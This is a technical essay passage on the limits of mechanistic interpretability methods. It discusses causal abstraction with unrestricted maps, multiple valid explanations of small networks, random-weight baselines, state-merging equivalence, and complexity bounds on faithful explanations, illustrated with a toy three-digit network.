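We wrote the list matching the rock's states to the computation's states afterwards, and we can't use it to work out what the rock would have done if somebody had pressed a switch. David Chalmers therefore also required that the system divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise by comparing the network and the explanation under matching interventions, but it still doesn't limit the choice of τ, the map from the network's states to the explanation's states.

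### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this gap is enough to make causal abstraction trivial. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates an activation h and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function φ in place of the rotation. A swap then applies φ to both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and applies φ⁻¹ to the result. The explanation map τ reads each variable from its own coordinates of φ(h).

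The theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Distinct inputs yield distinct activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the network produce it.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
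- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, for all swaps built from real inputs.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random real-valued weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1. The third can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may have words that no activation can produce, but this seems rare in practice. The simplest three-digit network doesn't satisfy the second assumption, so no τ was possible for the false explanation that adds b and c first.

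The proof builds φ one layer at a time. Each variable of the algorithm is assigned one coordinate of φ(h), and at least one coordinate is left over. Among the activations that occur without a swap at that layer, φ ensures that no two have the same number in any coordinate. Any single coordinate therefore identifies the whole activation, so τ can be a lookup table from that coordinate to the algorithm's value. Such a φ exists because there are countably many of these activations but uncountably many real numbers.

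After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source while the others identify the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the construction has not yet determined what φ⁻¹ returns for it. The proof uses an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Because networks are continuous, uncountably many nearby activations lead to the same output, so every combination can have its own activation.

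For example, suppose we change the three-digit network so that its hidden state is (a + b, t), where t is a different number for each of the 16 pairs (a, b) and the later layers ignore it. According to the false explanation, the network stores a and b separately and adds b and c first. Let φ map the hidden state to two coordinates that each contain a code for the whole pair, and let τ read a from the first coordinate and b from the second. Suppose the base input is 3, 1, 1 and the source input begins 0, 3. Replacing the base's b coordinate with the source's gives (code for (3, 1), code for (0, 3)), which should behave like a = 3 and b = 3. So we define φ⁻¹ to map this combination to a hidden state whose first number is 6. The network then adds c = 1 and answers yes, as the false explanation predicts.

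Two codes can be combined in 256 ways, 240 of which never occur naturally. Filling in φ⁻¹ for those 240 combinations makes the explanation pass every swap of a or b. φ uses t even though the later layers never do, and φ⁻¹ already contains the answer to each swap.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the original DAS experiments with increasingly powerful maps: the identity, which swaps individual neurons; a linear map of the kind DAS uses; and a reversible neural network.

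The main task was hierarchical equality, the comparison of two pairs described earlier, but with lists of four numbers instead of shapes. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer. With the reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The drop therefore depended on the choice of map, and doesn't by itself show that the network had stopped using the results of those checks by the third layer.

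The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights. The theorem does not cover these networks because they can't do the task.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and works out the answer from there. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain the item but that the reversible network was too small to use it. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as a sign that the maps in the theorem are hard to learn, but the difficulty seems to apply only to this algorithm.

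The results on language models were more extreme. Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete a sentence with the right name, as in the task with Mary and John. The proposed algorithm chooses between the names using one internal variable, which records the order in which they appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The fully trained small models scored somewhat lower than their untrained versions.

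The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. A perfect IIA can therefore mean quite different things, depending on how much of the computation the map itself performs.

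### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

The problem also arises without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of *identifiability* from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the chosen standard.

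They tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, the function whose subcircuits had already proved hard to tell apart by their outputs. They searched it in both of the ways that researchers usually work:

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons feeding into it, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.
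- Starting from algorithms, they tested two candidates and looked for places in the network where swaps would match the algorithm's steps. Both candidates achieved a perfect IIA, and between them they did so in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first mapping. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues skipped the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

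The researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Large networks can't be searched exhaustively, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Consider a neuron that adds two binary inputs, x and y, giving an activation of 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 1.5. The search counts these as two interpretations, but both are correct, coarse descriptions of the same sum. Two mappings that place a variable in different neurons may also both be right if the network stores it twice. Two explanations conflict when one denies something the other asserts, for example when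 one places a variable in a single neuron and nowhere else, and the other places it in a different neuron.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability more generally. A researcher first fixes the questions an explanation should answer, the forms it may take and the measure of error. Each candidate explanation e then has an expected error L(e). The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate minimises L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. More data give a better estimate of L but can't separate two candidates for which L is equally low. In that case, the researcher can make the task identifiable only by changing the candidates or the questions.

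### Keeping the map simple

The most common way to limit the candidates is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction in the theorem, since a linear map can't act as an arbitrary lookup table. In the Pythia experiment, the IIA of linear maps also rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear maps can partly learn the task themselves.

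A rotation can also support a false explanation. Suppose the hidden state of the three-digit network is (a + b, 10b), and the later layers round the first number to the nearest whole number and ignore the second. Rotate the axes by about 6 degrees, so that one of the new directions is (0.1, 0.995), and swap only the part of the state along it. If the source pair is (a′, b′), the first number changes by

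0.01(a′ − a) + 1.005(b′ − b).

The result is always within 0.05 of a + b′, so after rounding the network behaves as if only b had changed. Swapping along the perpendicular direction changes only a, with an equally small error. So the explanation that keeps a and b separate and adds b and c first passes all these swaps, even though the later layers have no access to b on its own. As with the dormant pathway, the effect comes from a part of the state that the network does not use.

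Setting the second number to zero exposes the mistake. No output changes, whereas a network that had stored b there and needed it would start to make errors. When several explanations pass the same interventions, the other remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends is to add interventions for which the explanations predict different results. Dropping a test can never help, because every explanation that passed all the tests would still pass the remaining ones.

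Linear maps can also miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. They know of no variable that a pretrained large language model uses and encodes non-linearly, though some features in such models take up several dimensions.

A simple map may miss a real variable, while a powerful one may appear to find a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and nobody has a principled rule for how powerful the map should be. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. Requiring simplicity doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. The XOR networks had thousands of explanations even though each logic gate was a simple division of one neuron's values, and Méloux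 and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit could not single one out.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. It works like a lookup table, which has no entries for new inputs, so an obvious test is to train φ on some inputs and measure IIA on others.

Whether new inputs reveal a flawed map depends heavily on how much they differ from the training inputs. The maps for untrained Pythia models scored perfectly even on held-out sentences. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA fell to a low level. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than their order.

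This makes new names a much better test than new sentences. Testing on new names also fits the purpose of most explanations, which is to predict what a network will do in unchecked cases. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which researchers used linear maps to locate a variable that a language model used to compute whether a price lay between two numbers. Locating such variables helped predict whether models would succeed on variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

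The test can't be applied to the three-digit network if the researcher has already used all 64 inputs, and XOR has only four inputs. A map that fails on new inputs might still be correct for the inputs it originally covered, because a network can use different mechanisms for different inputs. A false explanation can also pass the test. The one in the rotation example follows from a formula that holds for every pair, so a researcher could fit the rotation on a few pairs and it would work on the rest.

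### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if some map, however strange, lets somebody control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that all true statements of this kind are explanatory.

The example is again the task with two pairs of items. One circuit checks whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four items in a single step. It never checks the second pair. But we can define a new variable that is true whenever the first result agrees with the final answer. This variable always has the value that a check on the second pair would give, so under this recoding the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs and compares them. The drawback is that to set the result for the first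 pair, we have to replace the mechanism that computes the final answer with one that ignores the first pair, rather than just change a stored value.

The mapping therefore does not determine what the circuit represents. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we say she does so by representing whether the two faces have the same expression. We would expect her to still solve it when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. We would have no reason to expect this of a circuit that computes everything in one step. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a good explanation should use states that are native to the way the system works and learns, because those are the ones likely to extend to new cases.

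The disjunction problem also arises when choosing between algorithms. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with that mistake built in fits the network better than the original algorithm does, so calling the case an error means preferring the algorithm that fits less well.

This position is reasonable, but it leaves the difficulty unresolved. Most people who ask whether a network implements an algorithm want to know whether the algorithm explains its behaviour, and that now depends on generalisation and on what counts as native. Geiger and colleagues also go too far when they find it hard to imagine wanting more from an explanation of one fixed behaviour in one fixed network. With the lookup table in φ⁻¹, the researcher controls the output, but only through answers that the researcher supplied. An auditor still can't tell from this whether the network stores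 b, even if nobody will ever run the network on a new input.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Requiring a single explanation of a network may be too strict. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. On a pragmatic view, several explanations of a network are equally acceptable if each lets people predict and control it.

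The comparison holds only if the explanations agree about everything that matters to the user. The AND and OR readings of a neuron that adds x and y can coexist, and so can the exact-sum and threshold explanations if each includes its error. But somebody who wants to delete information about b from the network needs to know whether the second number in its hidden state has any effect. If two explanations disagree about this, that person can't rely on both, even if both have passed every swap so far.

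*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a middle position that seems right. Researchers may choose different questions for different purposes, and no single explanation is correct for all of them. Once they have chosen a question, the evidence may fit only one explanation or several. If it fits several, they should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find. Even people who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

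### Comparing every finding with a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes that researchers routinely check a finding about a trained network by applying the same method to copies of the network with randomised weights. They should accept the finding only if the trained network's score is unusual compared with the scores of the random copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a trained network that scores better than all of them just meets the usual 5% threshold.

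The comparison is stricter than checking whether a result beats chance, because the sentiment classifier beat chance even on an untrained BERT. The *Dead Salmons* paper reports that, for probes, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made others look much smaller.

Comparing trained models with untrained ones reveals the problem with flexible maps. Untrained Pythia models reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with a non-linear map, so an equally good score on a trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. A high score with a linear map would be better evidence, because linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training.

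A researcher can randomise all the weights or just one block of layers, use a partly trained copy, shuffle the labels or apply a random rotation to the activations. Each comparison tests a different claim. For example, a random rotation is useful for testing whether individual neurons have special meanings, but it hardly affects a linear probe, which can learn the rotated directions.

The paper describes this safeguard as a low bar. Passing it can show that a finding depends on training, but not that the finding is the only explanation or the right one. In the rotation example, training might have produced the hidden state (a + b, 10b). Random networks would then score much worse, so the false explanation would pass this comparison too.

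### When two explanations are the same

Counting rival explanations requires a way to tell when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if they have the same *implementations*, meaning that they explain exactly the same networks. This lets a researcher ask whether two networks work in the same way without first knowing how either works. If a small model and a large one are equivalent on some task, researchers only need to study the small one.

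No one can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They take a network and alter components that don't contribute to its behaviour on the task, which should leave its explanation unchanged. They then measure how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's, and the reverse. For two networks, A and B, they ask whether a variant of A is at least as close to another variant of A as it is to a variant of B, and then ask the same question starting from B. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds, their score, called *congruity*, is

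1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two families of variants are indistinguishable, each answer is yes about half the time, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If every variant is closer to its own family, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

The first test of congruity used transformers built from known programs. Six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, each decided whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each program was converted into a transformer, from which 100 variants were generated. Networks that shared a program had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how different the programs were.

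Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name, using one circuit that earlier researchers had found in the GPT-2 models and a different one found in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, across models from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

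A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next word or punctuation mark in ordinary text, and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all predictions. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions.

The experiment with known programs is the most convincing, because its variants had different architectures as well as different weights. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and design, so the low score between them may partly reflect those differences rather than different algorithms. The score must also depend on how much the researcher alters the unneeded components. Very small changes would keep every variant close to its own family and push the congruity of any two separately trained networks towards 0. The researcher also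 needs to know which components are unneeded, which is uncertain if many circuits fit equally well.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar activations can establish. Roughly,

distance between explanations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms,

where κ measures how far apart two implementations of the same explanation can be. When an explanation is specific about the network's internals, κ is small, and similar activations are good evidence of equivalence. When it is vague or the maps are unrestricted, κ is large and the bound guarantees very little. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is the extreme case, in which networks with nothing in common except their outputs can all implement the same algorithm.

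Treating equivalent explanations as one shortens the list of rivals, but more than one may remain. A neuron that adds x and y supports both the AND reading and the OR reading. By Sun and Toneva's definition, these are different explanations, because a neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1 supports AND alone.

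## When distinct inputs can be treated as equivalent

The AND reading of a neuron that adds two binary inputs groups activations of 0 and 1 together, while the OR reading groups 1 and 2. Every explanation map groups inputs in this way. Two inputs, x and x′, fall into the same class if

τ(h(x)) = τ(h(x′)),

and the explanation's rule then has to treat them alike.

These classes make explanations simple. A table of the three-digit network's answers for every pair (a, b) and every c has 16 × 4 = 64 entries. Replacing the pair with its exact sum reduces the table to 28 entries, and replacing it with one of the two threshold values reduces it to 8. A formula such as "add c and compare with 6" is even shorter, but it works only because the sum has already replaced the pair.

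### Merging by the network and merging by the explanation

The simplest version of the three-digit network maps (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) to the same hidden state, so nothing in that state distinguishes the three pairs. An explanation of the state can therefore treat them as equivalent without omitting any information the state contains.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability 1, any two different prompts leave a standard language model in different states at the last word. The distance between the two final states is an analytic function of the model's weights, which means it is very smooth. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has probability zero of hitting. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts.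 It then proves that training by gradient descent cannot move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. The proof requires analytic components, so it does not cover networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and therefore has a corner at zero.

They also looked for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same internal state, among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found none in any model they tried. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.62 apart, far above the cutoff of one millionth for counting as a collision. They also reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly from the states at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

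Any useful explanation of a language model's activations therefore treats as equivalent some inputs that the network represents differently. This need not be a fault, because the difference may not affect later layers. Nikolaou and colleagues' result, which they call a sound foundation for probing, concerns what the states contain, not what later layers use. Distinct activations can even make false explanations easier to fit, since Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps depends on activations being distinct.

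An explanation can also distinguish between inputs that the network treats as equivalent, if their activations differ in a way that later layers ignore. For example, in one version of the three-digit network, the state included an unused number t that identified each pair of digits a and b. A researcher who reads a and b from t is right that the state contains both digits, and would be wrong only to add that the network uses them separately.

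### When a merge is harmless

You can merge two states without causing any errors if every possible continuation leads to the same output from both. For the hidden state h(a, b), the continuation is the last digit, c:

| a + b | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | yes |
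| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The rows for 0, 1 and 2 are identical because adding a digit up to 3 cannot bring these sums to 6. Merging them leaves five classes: {0, 1, 2}, 3, 4, 5 and 6. An explanation with these five values gets all 64 inputs right. It also passes every test that swaps the hidden state, although the network has different states for sums of 0, 1 and 2.

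Sums of 4, 5 and 6 can't be treated as equivalent because they can lead to different answers. When c is 1, for example, 5 and 6 lead to yes, but 4 leads to no. The threshold explanation merges these three sums and also merges 3 with the smaller sums. Each merge causes four of the explanation's eight errors.

The 87.5% agreement is the best that any explanation with these two classes can achieve. When pairs in the same class need different outputs for the same c, any rule based only on the class and c gets some of them wrong. It makes the fewest errors by giving the output that most of the pairs need. For low sums with c = 3, four pairs need yes and six need no, so there are at least four errors. High sums add at least one more when c is 0 and three when c is 1, for a minimum of eight.

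The test for a harmless merge comes from automata theory, the study of simple machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode defined two sequences as equivalent if, whatever symbols are added to both, the machine accepts both or rejects both. They proved that the number of classes under this *Myhill–Nerode equivalence* equals the number of states in the smallest machine that accepts the same sequences. By the same reasoning, the smallest exact explanation of h(a, b) uses five values. Equivalent states also stay equivalent after reading the same next symbol, so the merged description can still be updated one symbol at a time.

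Whether two sums are equivalent depends on which continuations are possible. If c could run to 5, merging 0, 1 and 2 would fail, because c = 5 raises a sum of 1 to 6 but a sum of 0 only to 5, and c = 4 raises a sum of 2 to 6 but a sum of 1 only to 5. Each of the seven sums would then need its own class. If c were always 2, two classes would be enough and the threshold explanation would be exact. Even in the original task, sums of 0, 1 and 2 are equivalent only after the second digit. After the first digit, two digits remain, and the continuation 2, 3 leads to yes from a sum of 1 but to no from a sum of 0. A claim that two inputs are equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies D.

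Whether two inputs are equivalent also depends on what counts as an output. If a network outputs the sum of its inputs, inputs with different sums are not equivalent. A language model outputs probabilities, which seldom match exactly, so a researcher has to allow some tolerance. But a tolerance of 0.01 doesn't divide states into classes, because 0.50 matches 0.51 and 0.51 matches 0.52, but 0.50 doesn't match 0.52. To get classes, the researcher has to draw boundaries, and some nearly identical states will fall on opposite sides.

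### Continuations that are too short

Nobody can try every continuation of a text, but for a finite machine this isn't necessary. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) defines two states as i-equivalent if they agree on all continuations of up to i symbols, and notes that for a machine with n states, i = n − 2 is always enough to establish full equivalence. Nobody has a comparable number for a language model, and testing only continuations that are too short can be very misleading.

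*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a test of single moves can almost entirely miss that a model treats distinct positions as equivalent. Its example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board treats all positions as the same. If each column has room for 1,000 disks, the model's next move is still legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

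"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem to evaluate models trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. A natural explanation is that such a model tracks the current intersection and the destination. This explanation treats all routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination as equivalent. If it is right, the model should allow the same further turns after any of them.

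| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Routes to the same state treated alike | Differences between states recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

In the model trained on random walks, a linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations 99% of the time, but the model treated two routes to the same state differently in half of the cases. The probe's success therefore did not guarantee that the explanation could treat those routes as equivalent. The test for equivalence is strict, since it counts a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. Two routes can fail because a turn's probability is just above 1% after one route and just below 1% after the other.

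Vafa and colleagues also forced the models to detour by replacing some of their turns with the legal turn they ranked lowest. With detours at 10% of turns, the share of routes that the model trained on shortest paths completed validly fell from 99% to 6%. The model trained on random walks still completed all of its routes validly. It had failed to merge many equivalent routes but was very good at separating different states, which suggests that separation mattered more for this task. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

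### Similar activations as a substitute

A researcher can also compare activations instead of trying continuations. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) does this for recurrent networks, which, like the three-digit network, read a sequence one symbol at a time. Its method merges two states if the network gives the same accept-or-reject output at both and their activations point in nearly the same direction.

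Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, turned the link between explanations and activations into a general condition. If E(x) is the explanation for an input, the activations at a layer are *consistent* with it when, for every pair of inputs,

|E(x) − E(x′)| ≤ ε implies |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ β(ε).

Inputs with similar explanations must have similar representations, and the function β sets how similar. This limits how far an explanation can group inputs that the network represents differently. Wolf and colleagues also define the converse, in which similar activations must have similar explanations. This limits how far an explanation can distinguish inputs that the network represents in nearly the same way.

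Consistency provably carries over to later layers. If each layer r stretches the distance between two activations by a factor of at most l_r, then β is multiplied by at most the product of those factors. The guarantee can weaken quickly, since four layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 3 could turn a difference of 0.1 into one of 8.1.

Consistency is useful only if the researcher reports β, because any explanation of activations within a bounded region passes when β is large enough. A merge can also cause errors when β is small. Suppose the hidden state of the three-digit network is the sum, written as one number. Merging 0, 1 and 2 joins states up to 2 apart and causes no errors, while merging only 4 and 5 joins states 1 apart but causes errors when c is 1. Distance is a reasonable guide where nearby states behave alike, but it misleads near a decision boundary.

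### Counting what a merge discards

The cost of a merge can also be put in bits. The pair (a, b) has 16 equally likely values, so it carries 4 bits. Merging the pairs leaves less:

| Description of (a, b) | Values | Bits carried | Errors in 64 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair itself | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Exact sum | 7 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Five classes | 5 | 2.11 | 0 |
| High or low | 2 | 0.95 | 8 |

Going from the pair to the five classes discards 1.89 bits and doesn't reduce accuracy. Going from five classes to two discards only another 1.15 bits, but it causes all the errors. Merging the sums 0, 1 and 2 discards 0.55 bits and is harmless. Merging 4, 5 and 6 discards the same amount, because the two groups have the same probabilities in reverse order, but it causes errors. The number of bits an explanation discards therefore doesn't show whether the network needed the discarded information.

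*Mapping entropy*, a measure that physicists developed for simplified descriptions of large molecules, has the same limitation. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, apply it to the hidden layers of small networks. They reduce each neuron to its sign, plus or minus, and then keep only some of the neurons. This merges all states that differ only in the discarded neurons. To measure the loss, they take the total probability of each merged class and share it equally among the class's members. If p(s) is the original probability of state s and p̄(s) is its probability after sharing, the mapping entropy is

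S = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / p̄(s)).

For example, sums of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 1/16, 2/16 and 3/16. Sharing their total probability equally gives each of them 2/16, and the mapping entropy is 0.047 bits. The result for 4, 5 and 6 is the same. Merging equally likely states adds nothing to the mapping entropy, so putting all 16 pairs (a, b) into a single class gives a mapping entropy of zero, although it destroys all 4 bits of information. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing selections of the same size, as Mele and colleagues do, than for deciding how far to simplify.

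Mele and colleagues tested their measure on networks whose structure they knew. In one, a hidden layer of 10 neurons contained five exact copies of each of two original neurons. The best selection of two neurons contained one from each group, although the method had no information about the groups. When a network learned the copies in training, the copies were slightly imperfect, and the smallest selection that represented both groups equally had four neurons. Mele and colleagues explain that the measure tracks whether neurons are statistically distinguishable, not whether they do the same job.

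Selections with low mapping entropy nevertheless preserved more accuracy than most random selections of the same size, on an artificial classification task and on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The advantage was clearest when at least half of the neurons were discarded. On the artificial task, the network's output threshold was readjusted after each selection, because accuracy would otherwise have fallen to about 50%. The statistics of the activations thus contain some evidence about which neurons matter, but not enough to establish that a merge is valid.

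### Explanations shorter than the model

The smallest exact explanation of h(a, b) has five values. Two recent papers examine whether exact explanations of large AI systems also have a minimum size. Both measure complexity by program length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that if an explanation g is simpler than the model f by more than a constant, so that

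K(g) < K(f) − c,

then g and f differ on at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f. But K(f) is already the length of the shortest program for f.

The theorem is correct but weaker than it may appear. It compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's behaviour, not with the model's weights. A network with a million weights might only check whether three digits add up to 6, and one line would then explain its behaviour exactly. The theorem also counts every possible input. The only disagreement might occur on an input nobody would ever use, and an explanation for a smaller D could be both shorter and exact. Since no program can calculate K(f) in general, nobody can use the theorem to tell whether a particular explanation is too short.

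Rao also gives a way to build an approximate explanation by merging. Suppose the inputs are d numbers between 0 and 1, and the output changes by at most L when the input moves one unit. Divide the space of inputs into small cubes and treat every input in a cube as if it were at the centre. The error stays below δ if there are at least

L√d / (2δ)

cubes along each side. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two input numbers need 64 cubes, but ten need more than a trillion. These figures apply to one crude way of grouping inputs, so they don't prove that a shorter explanation is impossible.

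Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the system performs. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the system's output probabilities to any precision. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the system gives to output y for input x, let |e| be the length of the explanation in bits, and let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Leaving out a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of |e|, their inequality is

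−log Q(y | x) + |e| ≥ C(y | x).

As in data compression, anyone who has the explanation can use the system's probabilities to encode y in about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program that produces y. If the right answers are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

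Suzuki and Wang conclude that a good AI system in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and interpretable. The inequality supports this less strongly than they suggest. A program can always produce y by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a one-page answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a page. Suzuki and Wang point out that the inequality also covers internal states if they count as part of the output. The minimum can then be much larger, because activations are so long. They acknowledge that C(y | x) is practically impossible to calculate for a complex environment.

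Neither proof rules out short explanations with a stated error. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to later work and recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

### Cheaper proofs, looser guarantees

Grouping inputs also reduces the work needed to prove that a network always gives the right answer. For the three-digit network, testing every input takes 64 checks. With the five classes, it takes 20, one for each combination of class and last digit, provided there is a proof that one member of a class can stand for the rest. For example, if a higher sum never turns a yes into a no, then a no for a sum of 2 guarantees a no for sums of 0 and 1.

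Using only "high" and "low" gives 8 combinations, but three of them contain inputs with different correct answers. A guarantee must hold in the worst case, so all 22 inputs in those combinations count as possible failures. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 42 out of 64, or 65.6%, although the network is always right and the threshold explanation matches it 87.5% of the time.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copied the number that received the most. The researchers used this explanation to write proofs of different lengths, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

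One set of proofs checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 17, 42, 8, 5, these include 17, 42, 17, 5 and 8, 42, 8, 5. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is also right on the input. Shorter proofs also group together all the other numbers that are well below the largest. Since these numbers receive little attention, these proofs assume the worst value for each group instead of checking every member.

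| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and assume the worst | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first grouping reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next reduces it by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. In the last row, the proof uses the worst case for each of two parts of the computation separately, even if the two worst cases can't occur on the same input. The better version avoids much of this loss by moving the predictable part of one quantity into the other before taking the worst case.

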